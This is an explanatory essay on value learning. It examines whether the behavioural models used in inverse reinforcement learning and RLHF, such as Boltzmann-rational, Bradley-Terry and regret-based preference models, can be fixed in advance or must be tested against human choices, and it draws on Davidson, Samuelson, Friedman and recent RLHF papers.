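# Must models of human preferences be tested against observed human behaviour?

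## What a preference model assumes before it sees any data

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want, instead of having a programmer write down the goal. It is a branch of artificial intelligence research, though psychologists, statisticians and economists were estimating tastes from choices long before it existed. Researchers pursue it because some goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define success at either task in terms of a robot's sensor readings, but most people can tell when a table is clean.

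A machine can't directly observe what people want. It can record which route a driver took, or which of two answers a reader chose, but to infer what the person wants from that record, it needs an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. Designers usually choose that assumption before they collect any data. Researchers disagree about whether designers can justify it by reasoning alone or must test it against how people actually behave.

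### Rewards, conduct and Bayes' rule

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each step along the way, that stands for how much a person wants it. A behavioural model is the assumed rule that says how likely each action or choice is, given a reward function. The two together make up a preference model, a whole account of the person. Bayes' rule then turns observed conduct D into a verdict on each candidate reward function R:

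P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, the weight each reward function had before anyone observed the person. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the observed conduct if R were what the person wanted. Computing it requires a behavioural model. A reward function gains weight when it makes the observed conduct likely under that model, and loses weight when it makes the conduct unlikely. The behavioural model does not change unless the designer has included it among the unknowns.

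The best-known use of this scheme is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed actions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) relaxed this assumption. It supposed that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so that the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. At each step, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. The paper justified this distribution by saying that it satisfies these assumptions and "is easy to reason with", and tested the method on simulated agents in randomly generated environments. Neither the justification nor the tests are evidence about people, and the paper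 did not present them as such.

### The two standard formulas

The exponential rule has a name. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(choose c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(k)), with the sum running over every available option k

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best option approaches 1. When an action has later consequences, as a move in a game does, the value in the exponent is usually the total reward expected from taking the action and then acting optimally.

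Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula can be applied to very different kinds of behaviour. They treated a demonstration as a choice among all the routes the person could have taken, and switching off a robot as a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on. They also derived the Boltzmann rule from the assumption that people fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the distributions consistent with that shortfall, the Boltzmann rule has the most entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions.

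With only two options on offer, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here the scale of the rewards includes β, and the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88 percent.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this second formula to Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives the version above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same model from an axiom about choice. Under this axiom,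 when some options are removed from a menu, a person's probabilities of picking the remaining ones are the original probabilities rescaled to sum to one. When two options remain, this gives the Bradley-Terry model. Luce argued for the axiom in simple decisions, but noted that in complex ones the result probably depends on how the person sorts the options along the way.

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen such derivations, including ones based on maximum entropy, sudden-death play-offs and the playground game of conkers. A derivation from an axiom shows what follows if people satisfy the axiom, not whether they do. Some of the details make little difference. For example, Thurstone's older model uses a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, but the fitted results are usually very similar.

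Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way of training language models, adopted the formula. It learns a reward function from people's comparisons and uses it to train a system. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and say which they preferred. They assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on the reward summed over its length, citing both Bradley and Terry and the choice rule of Luce and Shepard. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This was one of several changes they made based on early experiments. Finally, they applied no discounting, which amounts to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, though they acknowledged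 in a footnote that building in a discount, or inferring one, would also have been reasonable.

The formula has kept its place since. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a reward model and describes it as a useful approximation that often works well. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls it foundational too, and adds that people violate both of its main assumptions in practice: that preferences depend only on differences in reward, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Some such assumption is unavoidable all the same. As Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out, the algorithm cannot observe a person's reward function, so its designer has to assume, openly or not, some account of how people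 turn rewards into answers. (They use "preference model" for that account alone, where the terms above would have "behavioural model".)

### Fifty dollars now or sixty next week

A small example shows how much can depend on the assumption. A person chooses 50 dollars now over 60 dollars next week. To exclude noise, suppose that people always take the option that scores higher at the moment of choice. Let the 50 dollars now be worth 50 units to this person, and the 60 dollars next week be worth v units.

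An analyst whose model has no present bias, meaning no extra pull towards whatever is immediate, concludes that v is below 50 and that the person prefers the 50. A second analyst uses a model that multiplies the value of anything delayed by 0.7. If the 60 is worth its full 60 units, it scores 60 × 0.7 = 42 at the moment of choice, which is less than 50, so the person still takes the 50. This analyst can say that the person values the 60 more but gave in to present bias. However, a v of 40 fits the choice equally well, as does any other value up to 50 / 0.7, or about 71.

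Both analysts have the same record of the same choice. The number 0.7 came from outside it.

Economists have tried to measure that number. The model with a single markdown for everything that is not immediate, on top of ordinary steady discounting, goes by the name of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. After correcting for selective reporting, Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, put the average factor at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for rewards other than money. If the 60 is worth 60, the choice flips at 50 / 60, about 0.83. Ignoring steady discounting over the one week, the possibilities look like this:

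| Factor on anything delayed | Score of the 60, if worth 60 | What taking the 50 implies | Can the 60 be worth 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 60 | v below 50 | No |
| 0.938 (average for money) | 56.3 | v below 53.3 | No |
| 0.750 (average for other rewards) | 45 | v below 66.7 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 42 | v below 71.4 | Yes |

So the 0.7 in the example is a strong bias for choices about money. An analyst who accepted present bias but used the average figure for money would reach nearly the same conclusion as the analyst who ignored it, though that average may not fit this person.

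Observing more choices would help with part of the problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Present bias can produce this pair of choices but discounting at a constant rate cannot, so behaviour is evidence about which model is right. It is less clear that the pair shows whether the patient choice or the hasty one reflects what the person wants.

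### What a designer can fix in advance

People who argue about "the model" often mean different parts of it. One part is the form of the behavioural model, meaning the influences on conduct that it can represent. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, give an imagined case in which the form alone changes the conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last possible day. They ran two kinds of inference on her record. The first allowed only for optimal choice plus random noise, and after six days of waiting it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to about where it had started, because the inference now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward falls off steeply at first and then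 more slowly, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care. Alice is simulated, so the result concerns the inference rather than any real procrastinator.

Two designers can agree on the Boltzmann form but disagree about its parameters, such as β. In the 50-dollar example without present bias, suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, with equal prior weight. In one, the 60 is worth 60 and the 50 is worth 50; in the other, these values are reversed. With β at 0.1 per unit, taking the 50 lowers the probability that the person values the 60 more from 50 percent to 27. With β at 0.01, which models a much noisier person, it falls only to about 48. Restoring the present-bias factor of 0.7, with β at 0.1, gives 43. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the discount rate in IRL is also a free parameter, which the designer must either assume or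 fit.

A preference model also assumes a range of possible rewards and a set of options the person chose from, and either can be wrong. Suppose the person took the 50 dollars because rent was due that evening. A reward function that depends only on the number of dollars cannot represent this, so no setting of β or the present-bias factor will recover the true explanation. Or suppose the person never heard the offer of 60. Then they were choosing between 50 dollars and nothing, and their choice carries no information about the 60. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk wherever the designer has to guess the person's options, as with demonstrations. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking.

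Designers do not have to fix all of this. Evans and colleagues inferred the person's beliefs, noise level, discount rate and type of time inconsistency together with the rewards. This left much less to fix in advance, but they still had to decide which kinds of error were possible and assign each a starting probability.

### Describing conduct and finding wants

Whether a model describes what people do is a separate question from whether it finds what they want. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this distinction to separate two uses of IRL. If the goal is for a machine to imitate an expert, it matters little whether the inferred reward matches the expert's real aims, as long as the imitation improves, but if the goal is to learn a person's preferences, almost nothing else matters. Skalse and Abate focus on the second use. They consider all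 the standard behavioural models misspecified, meaning that the models don't match how people really act, and they doubt that anyone will ever build one with no misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains.

A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts a cigarette tomorrow will be right, even if it wrongly assumes that the person wants to keep smoking. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, and a system that understands the goal but makes a few small mistakes about the details can easily score lower. This is a toy example, and they concede that closer observation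 of how the person works might expose the error, but it does show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the right reward function.

Four positions have formed around these questions.

- **Fix the model in advance.** A designer may choose the behavioural model on grounds of principle or convenience, and can even coach people to answer in its terms, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attempted for rules based on partial return (the reward summed over a stretch of behaviour) and regret (how far the stretch falls short of the best decisions available).
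- **Test it against conduct.** A behavioural model is a factual claim about people, so it should have to predict conduct that played no part in building it before anyone relies on the rewards it yields.
- **Conduct cannot settle the matter alone.** Observation is necessary, but since the same conduct fits many combinations of wants and mistakes, a point that has the backing of an impossibility result, someone must also supply a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error.
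- **Conduct is the wrong standard.** What people do is not what a machine acting for them ought to answer to, so a model could pass every behavioural test and still aim at the wrong thing.

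## The case for fixing the model in advance

A designer might defend an untested assumption in a preference model as part of what the word "preference" means. The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to hold this view of coherence, which is roughly the requirement that a person's beliefs and wants fit together. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C does not also prefer C to A. If he was right, a designer who assumes coherence is making no guess about people's behaviour that needs checking.

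### Coherence as a condition of having preferences

People's choices depend on both their beliefs and their wants. An observer who knows one can infer the other from someone's choices, but can't infer either from the choices alone. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, describes the solution that Davidson took from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

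Offer someone two bets on an event E. The first pays 11 dollars if E happens and nothing if it doesn't. The second pays nothing if E happens and 11 dollars if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the person gives to E, and u the value they place on each outcome. The expected utility of a bet is the average of these values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is:

First bet: p·u(11) + (1 − p)·u(0)

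Second bet: p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(11)

The two bets differ in expected utility by (2p − 1)(u(11) − u(0)). If the person is indifferent between them but would rather have 11 dollars than nothing, then p must be one half. The experimenter now knows one of the person's beliefs and can use further bets on E to measure wants. Suppose the person is also indifferent between a bet that pays x or y and a bet that pays w or z. Then u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z), so the gap in value between x and z equals the gap between w and y. With enough of these comparisons, the experimenter can build a scale of how much the person values each outcome.

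Every step assumes that the person maximises expected utility, that their values stay the same from one bet to the next, and that their preferences are transitive (if they prefer a to b and b to c, they prefer a to c). Without these assumptions, an observer could not infer anything specific from the person's indifference between two bets. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson compared this to measurement in physics. Nobody can assign weights to objects unless "heavier than" is transitive, and it is hard to describe an experiment that would persuade anyone that it isn't. He thought preference was a similar but less extreme case. He could not say what should convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, all at the same time. He concluded that an observer can attribute a preference only "against a background of coherent attitudes".

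David Lewis, another American philosopher, put the problem more generally in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He asked what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis proposed several principles that any answer must respect. One is that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis called charity, is that we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring roughly what he ought to, given his life history. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first principle constrains the likelihood and the second works more like a prior, because it gives little weight to a reward function on which Karl wants things that no human with his history would want.

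This argument is strongest against the proposal to rely on observation alone. An experimenter who wants to test whether a man's preferences are transitive must first decide how the man understood his options. In Davidson's example, a man takes an apple rather than a pear. He may be choosing the fruit on the left, the red one, or the one he saw first. If he later takes a pear from the left, he has either reversed his preference or acted on the same one again, and the experimenter cannot tell which without some view of what he wants.

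Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on choice with Davidson in the 1950s, did not think this set psychology apart. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he pointed out that a physicist who wants to know whether a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and that researchers developed the theory of experimental design for this purpose. An experimenter can swap the apple and the pear. Researchers also study which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, without any conversation about the options. Suppes found it hard to think of anything that researchers had investigated more thoroughly than transitivity. *Rationality and Charity* (1983), a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, raises a related objection. It argues that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret people's behaviour as irrational, and that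 it can even be legitimate to translate what someone says as a contradiction.

An experimenter who swaps the fruit still has to assume some coherence, because the swap helps only if the man's taste for apples is the same before and after it. But the experimenter can assume that most of a person's preferences are stable while testing a few, and then test others. Davidson's argument shows that nobody can doubt all of a person's coherence at once and still attribute preferences to them, but it doesn't show that any particular preference has to cohere with the rest.

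### What Davidson concluded from his own experiments

Davidson had first taken the opposite view. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) treated the claim that people maximise expected utility as a hypothesis, and tested it on each subject separately. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, then used choices between bets to find the amounts of money that the subject valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5.

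Davidson and colleagues were also strict about what would count as success. They thought an earlier experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, which assigned utilities to sums of money, had not properly checked whether the numbers meant anything. Suppose four outcomes get the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then the step from the first outcome to the second should matter as much to the person as the step from the third to the fourth, which implies particular choices between bets. If the person does not make those choices, Davidson and colleagues wrote, it is hard to say what significance the numbers have. An experiment could therefore fail to find a scale of preferences. Theirs found one for 15 of 19 subjects. For 12 of the 15, utility was not proportional to money, so the theory did better than a rule of picking the bet with the highest average payout. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement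 of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, extended the method to outcomes other than money, again to predict further choices.

They acknowledged that one weakness was the assumption that a subject would never change a choice during a session. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the fact that people do, and lists several ways to keep a theory of coherent preference anyway. A theorist can say that the subject made an error, or that the experimenter wrongly treated two options as the same, since winning a dollar now is not winning a dollar in ten minutes. A theorist can also count every reversal as indifference, though Davidson and Marschak thought this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". They instead wrote probabilities of choice into the axioms, so that some patterns of choice would be evidence against the theory.

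Davidson and Marschak's 17 subjects chose between bets that came in related sets of three. Of the eight possible patterns of answers to a set, two form a cycle, so someone choosing at random would produce cycles 25 percent of the time. The subjects produced them 13.4 percent of the time in the first session, 10.5 percent in the second and 7.4 percent in the third. Davidson and Marschak concluded only that certain implications of their theory explained the choices better than the assumption that people choose at random.

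The decline over the sessions mattered more to Davidson. In a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects became steadily more consistent without reward or feedback, and after six sessions all of them were close to perfect. If he took each person's real preference to be whichever option they chose most often, almost no inconsistencies remained. Davidson saw that a static theory such as Ramsey's could not predict this pattern, even though it seemed at first to support coherence, because making choices was changing later choices. He could not construct a formal theory that explained the pattern, and he gave up experimental psychology.

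Looking back in 1974, he instead took the same result to show how easy it is to interpret choices so that they form a rational pattern. When an inconsistency fades with repetition, he wrote, we are inclined to say that it was only apparent. This is a fair description of what interpreters do, but it seems a weak argument that they must do it, since the ease of finding a coherent reading is also a reason to worry that they will find one whether or not it is true.

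Lee thinks Davidson could have kept his earlier attitude. Physicists assume frictionless planes, knowing none exist, and add friction where the evidence requires it. Assumptions of rationality can work the same way. She also describes a drawback of holding them fixed. In the experiments of the 1950s, someone who chose one way and then the other between logically identical bets would have counted as indifferent. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did not need that definition, so they could describe such cases as reversals of preference and so discover that the wording of an offer affects what people choose. A learner that treats every such reversal as indifference cannot detect the effect of wording.

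### Noise and bias

Even if Davidson was right, a learning system needs a complete behavioural model with values for its parameters, not just the assumption that people are largely coherent.

Either analyst's reading, with or without present bias, makes sense of the person who took 50 dollars now over 60 next week. Davidson allowed for lapses such as present bias, and in the 1980s he suggested that a mind can have partly separate parts that conflict, as long as each part is more consistent than the whole. But he did not estimate how often people lapse or list the ways they do. The Boltzmann parameter β raises the same difficulty. How much the choice of 50 dollars reveals about the person's preferences depends heavily on β, and the concept of a preference does not favour one value of β over another.

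If charity favours any reading here, it is probably the one on which the person made no mistake. A single choice can always be read that way. Charity would therefore be a poor guide to biases, where a learner most needs guidance.

### Principles known by reflection

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made a stronger claim than Davidson's. In *Human Action* (1949), he defined action as purposeful behaviour and held that its basic principles resemble those of logic, because people know them by reflecting on what action is and no experience could refute them. To act is to try to bring about a more satisfactory state of affairs, so whoever acts prefers what they aim at to what they give up. A movement that involved no such preference would be something like a reflex rather than an action.

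There is something to this. A log of mouse clicks contains no choices until someone assumes that the clicks had a purpose, and it is hard to see how the log alone could establish that. The difficulty is how little follows. Mises considered the case of someone who takes a over b, then b over c, then c over a, and he denied that it showed any irrationality. The three acts happen at different times, however close together, and the person's scale of values may have changed in between. (Davidson's phrase "at a given time" leaves the same exit open.)

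If the person's rewards may change at every moment, some series of reward functions will fit any record perfectly. A learner given this record therefore has only three facts about three past moments, and no basis for predicting the fourth choice. To get a prediction, the designer has to assume that people's values are fairly stable, but Mises explicitly refused to count constancy as part of rationality. A principle compatible with all conduct makes no conduct more likely under one reward function than under another, so a learner can't use it to identify the right reward.

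Lionel Robbins, a British economist, took a more moderate line in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He thought that the basic postulates of economics, such as that people can arrange their options in an order of preference, were so familiar from everyday life that nobody needed a controlled experiment to establish them. This is an informal appeal to experience, and he did not extend it to quantities. He thought economists had to investigate how strongly demand for a good responds to its price (he used herrings as an example), and that the answer for one place and year might not hold for another. The noise level and the discount rate are quantities of this sort, so by Robbins's own distinction they need data.

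### What a proof can establish with no human data

A better argument for doing some of the work in advance is that researchers can prove mathematically what a set of answers would reveal if people followed a given behavioural model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* for two models of how people compare short stretches of behaviour, or segments.

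The usual model in RLHF looks only at partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within the segment:

partial return(σ) = Σ rₜ

P(prefer σ₁ to σ₂) = logistic(partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂))

Here σ is a segment, rₜ is the reward at step t, and "logistic" stands for the curve in the Bradley-Terry model. The alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed looks at regret, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the total future reward that a person can expect from situation s if they act optimally from then on, and let Q\*(s, a) be the total they can expect if they first take action a and then act optimally. Then:

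regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(prefer σ₁ to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

When each action has only one possible outcome, regret reduces to V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)). So unlike partial return, it includes the values of the segment's start and end states.

Suppose a walker is four steps from a goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment the walker takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The first segment has no regret. The second leaves the walker six steps from the goal, so the whole trip takes at least eight steps instead of four, which gives the segment a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment about 98 percent of the time.

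The theorem concerns identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would be enough to recover the reward function. The data are assumed to include every pair of segments of some fixed length, each compared infinitely many times by someone who follows the model exactly. The model is identifiable if every reward function and discount factor that best fits these comparisons makes the same courses of action optimal as the true ones. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. An optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the optimal segments are at the top of the ranking. A learner with unlimited data can reproduce this ranking, and the segments at the top show which actions are best in each situation. The proof requires only that the person prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly when the two are equal,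 so it doesn't depend on the exact curve or on whether there is any noise.

Partial return fails the same test, and their counterexample is simple. A person can take a safe action, which yields 0, or a risky one, which yields r_win or −10 with equal chance. Someone who compares segments by partial return, without noise, will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss for any positive value of r_win.

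| | r_win = 11 | r_win = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the risky action | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Risky | Safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

The partial-return answers are identical in the two cases, so the learner cannot infer from any number of them which action to take. The regret answers differ because regret depends on the quality of the decision, regardless of luck.

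Noise can make partial return work here if people make mistakes exactly as often as the logistic formula predicts. They would then pick the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when r_win is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. With unlimited data, a learner could tell these rates apart. But its choice of action would then depend on very rare mistakes following the assumed curve, which is a factual claim about how people make mistakes. The 10 percent of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for would produce errors hundreds of times more common than either.

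Two further failures occur with or without noise. First, adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But if the walker's reward changes from −1 to +1 per step, the best plan is to avoid the goal for ever. This can happen in any task where the number of steps can vary, and it may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Second, when segments are only one step long, as in the best-known uses of RLHF on language models, partial return gives no information about the discount factor, so the designer has to supply it.

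### From the proof to people

Knox and colleagues call this part of their work a normative analysis, meaning that it concerns which model we would want people to follow if we could choose. They tested the models on human raters separately, and the counterexample shows why this was necessary. When r_win is 11, a person who judges by regret must be indifferent between seeing the gamble win 11 and seeing it lose 10, and must prefer even the loss to seeing someone safely take 0. A poker coach might well answer like this, but it is much less obvious that an ordinary rater would. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. They also note that the regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

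Suppose the rater judges outcomes, but the learner assumes the rater judges regret. The rater always prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Under the regret model, the first answer is evidence for the risky action, and the second is equally strong evidence for the safe one. If the two comparisons come up equally often, the best fit is that the actions are equally good, whether r_win is 11 or 9. So a learner using the identifiable model can't find the best action either. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes a rater who judges regret.

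The proof can still save a designer a lot of work. A designer can know before recruiting any raters that, if people answered by noiseless partial return, collecting more of the same answers could never settle the gamble. Tests on people could not overturn this result, because it concerns what those answers contain. Similarly, anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must first assume some background coherence, even if any part of that assumption may later need correcting. Neither point establishes whether raters judge decisions or outcomes, or how often they make mistakes. A designer who chooses to train raters to judge by regret, instead of finding out how they already judge, still has to check that the training worked.

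## The case for testing models against behaviour, and what a test consists of

Economists faced a version of this problem long before anyone built a value learner. They had a theory of what people want, but could only observe what people bought. By 1938 they had stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity and worked instead with indifference curves, which show how much of one good a person would give up for more of another. That year the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that the theory still depended on introspection. He argued that nobody knows the shape of an indifference curve by introspection, and he suspected that economists believed in the usual shape mainly because it led to plausible predictions about demand, which would make their argument circular.

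Samuelson proposed to start from purchases. Suppose someone buys a basket of bread when they could have afforded a basket of fruit. His main assumption, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that this person will never buy the fruit when they could afford the bread. The axiom does not refer to feelings or utility, and a record of purchases can contradict it. Samuelson hoped to free the theory from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as the economist Alan Isaac quotes him in his lecture notes. By 1947 he had accepted that his approach and the utility approach could complement each other, and later economists mostly stressed that axioms about demand are equivalent to axioms about preference. His programme gave economists a way to test claims about utility, though it did not eliminate the concept.

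### Judging a theory by its predictions

Samuelson still found it useful to describe people as maximising something. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he noted that physicists describe Galileo's ball as rolling down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral, because this helps them predict its motion, even though the ball doesn't want anything. An economist who only needs to predict demand can likewise describe shoppers as maximising something and ignore what they want, but someone building a value learner can't, because the system is supposed to identify those wants.

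The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for judging theories by their predictions in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). He held that economists should not reject a theory for its unrealistic assumptions if it predicts well the events they built it to explain. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player calculates angles with formulas will predict his shots well, even though he does no such calculation. By this standard, the test of the Boltzmann rule is whether people choose at the rates it predicts, and it can pass even if nobody computes exponentials before choosing between two video clips. A designer needs data on people's choices to run that test.

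Samuelson argued against Friedman in 1963 that a theory implies its own assumptions, so a false assumption is a defect even when the theory's other predictions are accurate. The philosopher Daniel Hausman later compared Friedman to someone who judges a used car by a road test and sees no point in looking under the bonnet. A road test may be enough for a buyer who will only drive on similar roads, but a buyer planning a harder journey would want to know about a worn part. The same seems true of value learning, since a system that learns from people's past behaviour will have to act in situations that nobody has recorded. Its designer therefore has a reason to test the model's separate assumptions as well as its overall accuracy.

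### A wrong model that fits the data

In AI, the main argument for testing comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who warn that a learner can fit its data well and still infer the wrong reward. The learner adjusts the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour. If the behavioural model leaves out a real cause of what people do, the learner will try to fit the effects of that cause by changing the reward. They imagine a system that infers a person's goals from their keystrokes, where the person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. Standard models handle this badly, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others, so the system might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. Its predictions of further resets would then be correct for as long as the person kept forgetting.

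Designers can make similar mistakes about what people are able to do. If they wrongly assume that someone could have taken an action, the learner may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Designers can also be wrong about what people know. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. Even what counts as an action can be unclear. Suppose a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels actions in video would have to classify this as a choice or a reflex, and the learner could not correct a wrong label because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

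In each of these cases, the designer has fitted the reward function to the same data that the model explains, so a good fit is weak evidence that the behavioural model is right. To test the model, the designer needs something that the fitting could not adjust, such as a reward function known in advance, a contradiction that no reward function could explain, or behaviour that was not used in the fitting.

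### Teaching people a reward function

Experimenters can't observe people's reward functions, but they can assign them one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a driving game in which a vehicle lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for every coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal, which ended the game. After learning the rules, subjects looked at pairs of short segments of the game and said which they preferred. Because the experimenters knew the rewards, they could calculate the probability of each answer under each behavioural model.

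A common way to score a model is the cross-entropy loss, which RLHF also minimises when it learns a reward function. For each comparison, the experimenter takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The score is the average over all comparisons, and lower is better. Random guessing, which gives each answer a probability of one half, scores 0.69.

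Suppose two segments reach the goal in the same number of moves, but one collects two more coins. The reward difference is 2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose the segment with more coins. In fact, suppose only 60 percent do. The loss is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.881 + 0.4 × ln 0.119) ≈ 0.93

This score is worse than the coin's. The model predicted the majority choice correctly, but it assigned that choice such a high probability that it lost more on the 40 percent who chose the other segment than it gained on the rest.

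That does not yet refute the formula, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. A defender can say that people are noisier than the model assumed, and reduce β from 1 to about 0.2. The predicted rate is then 60 percent, and the loss falls to 0.67, the lowest any model could reach on this pair. But the defender then has nothing left to adjust when the segments differ by four coins instead of two. If a difference of two coins gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, a difference of four must give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so about 69 percent of people should choose the better segment.

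New pairs can show that this is wrong. If the first 60 percent came from a large sample, the model predicts that about 138 out of 200 new answers will favour the better segment, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 13. If 160 people chose that segment, the result would be evidence against the formula. Changing β would do little to improve the fit, because a value that raised the second prediction would also raise the first above 60 percent.

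The same design can compare two behavioural models. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one segment it makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on each, for a partial return of 0. In the other it makes two moves towards the goal and finds no coins, for a partial return of −2. With β at 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose the coins. But the detour leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most 42 points instead of 44. The detour has a regret of 2, so the regret model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose the moves towards the goal. A clear majority either way would count against one of the models, whatever the value of β.

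Some models make the same predictions unless the task involves luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a model based on the change in expected return, meaning the rewards in the segment plus the value of where it ends, minus the value of where it began. When every action has only one possible outcome, this model makes the same predictions as the regret model. To separate them, the game includes tunnels with random exits, one of which has a sheep on it. A vehicle that hits the sheep loses 50 points, and the game ends. Suppose entering a tunnel is the best decision in two segments, but the vehicle reaches a good exit in one and hits the sheep in the other. The regret model predicts an even split, because the decisions were equally good. The model based on expected return predicts that people will prefer the segment with the lucky exit.

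A known-reward test can refute a rule for turning rewards into choices. But a bad score may also mean that the subjects misunderstood the points or did not care about them, so the experimenter should check what they learned and perhaps pay them according to the points. A good score is evidence about people working from rewards someone else gave them. A rater comparing two essays has no such list of points and may answer differently.

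### Looking for contradictions

Economists have a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's rewards. Suppose a person chooses between bundles of two goods in two different weeks. The pairs below give the prices and quantities of each good:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
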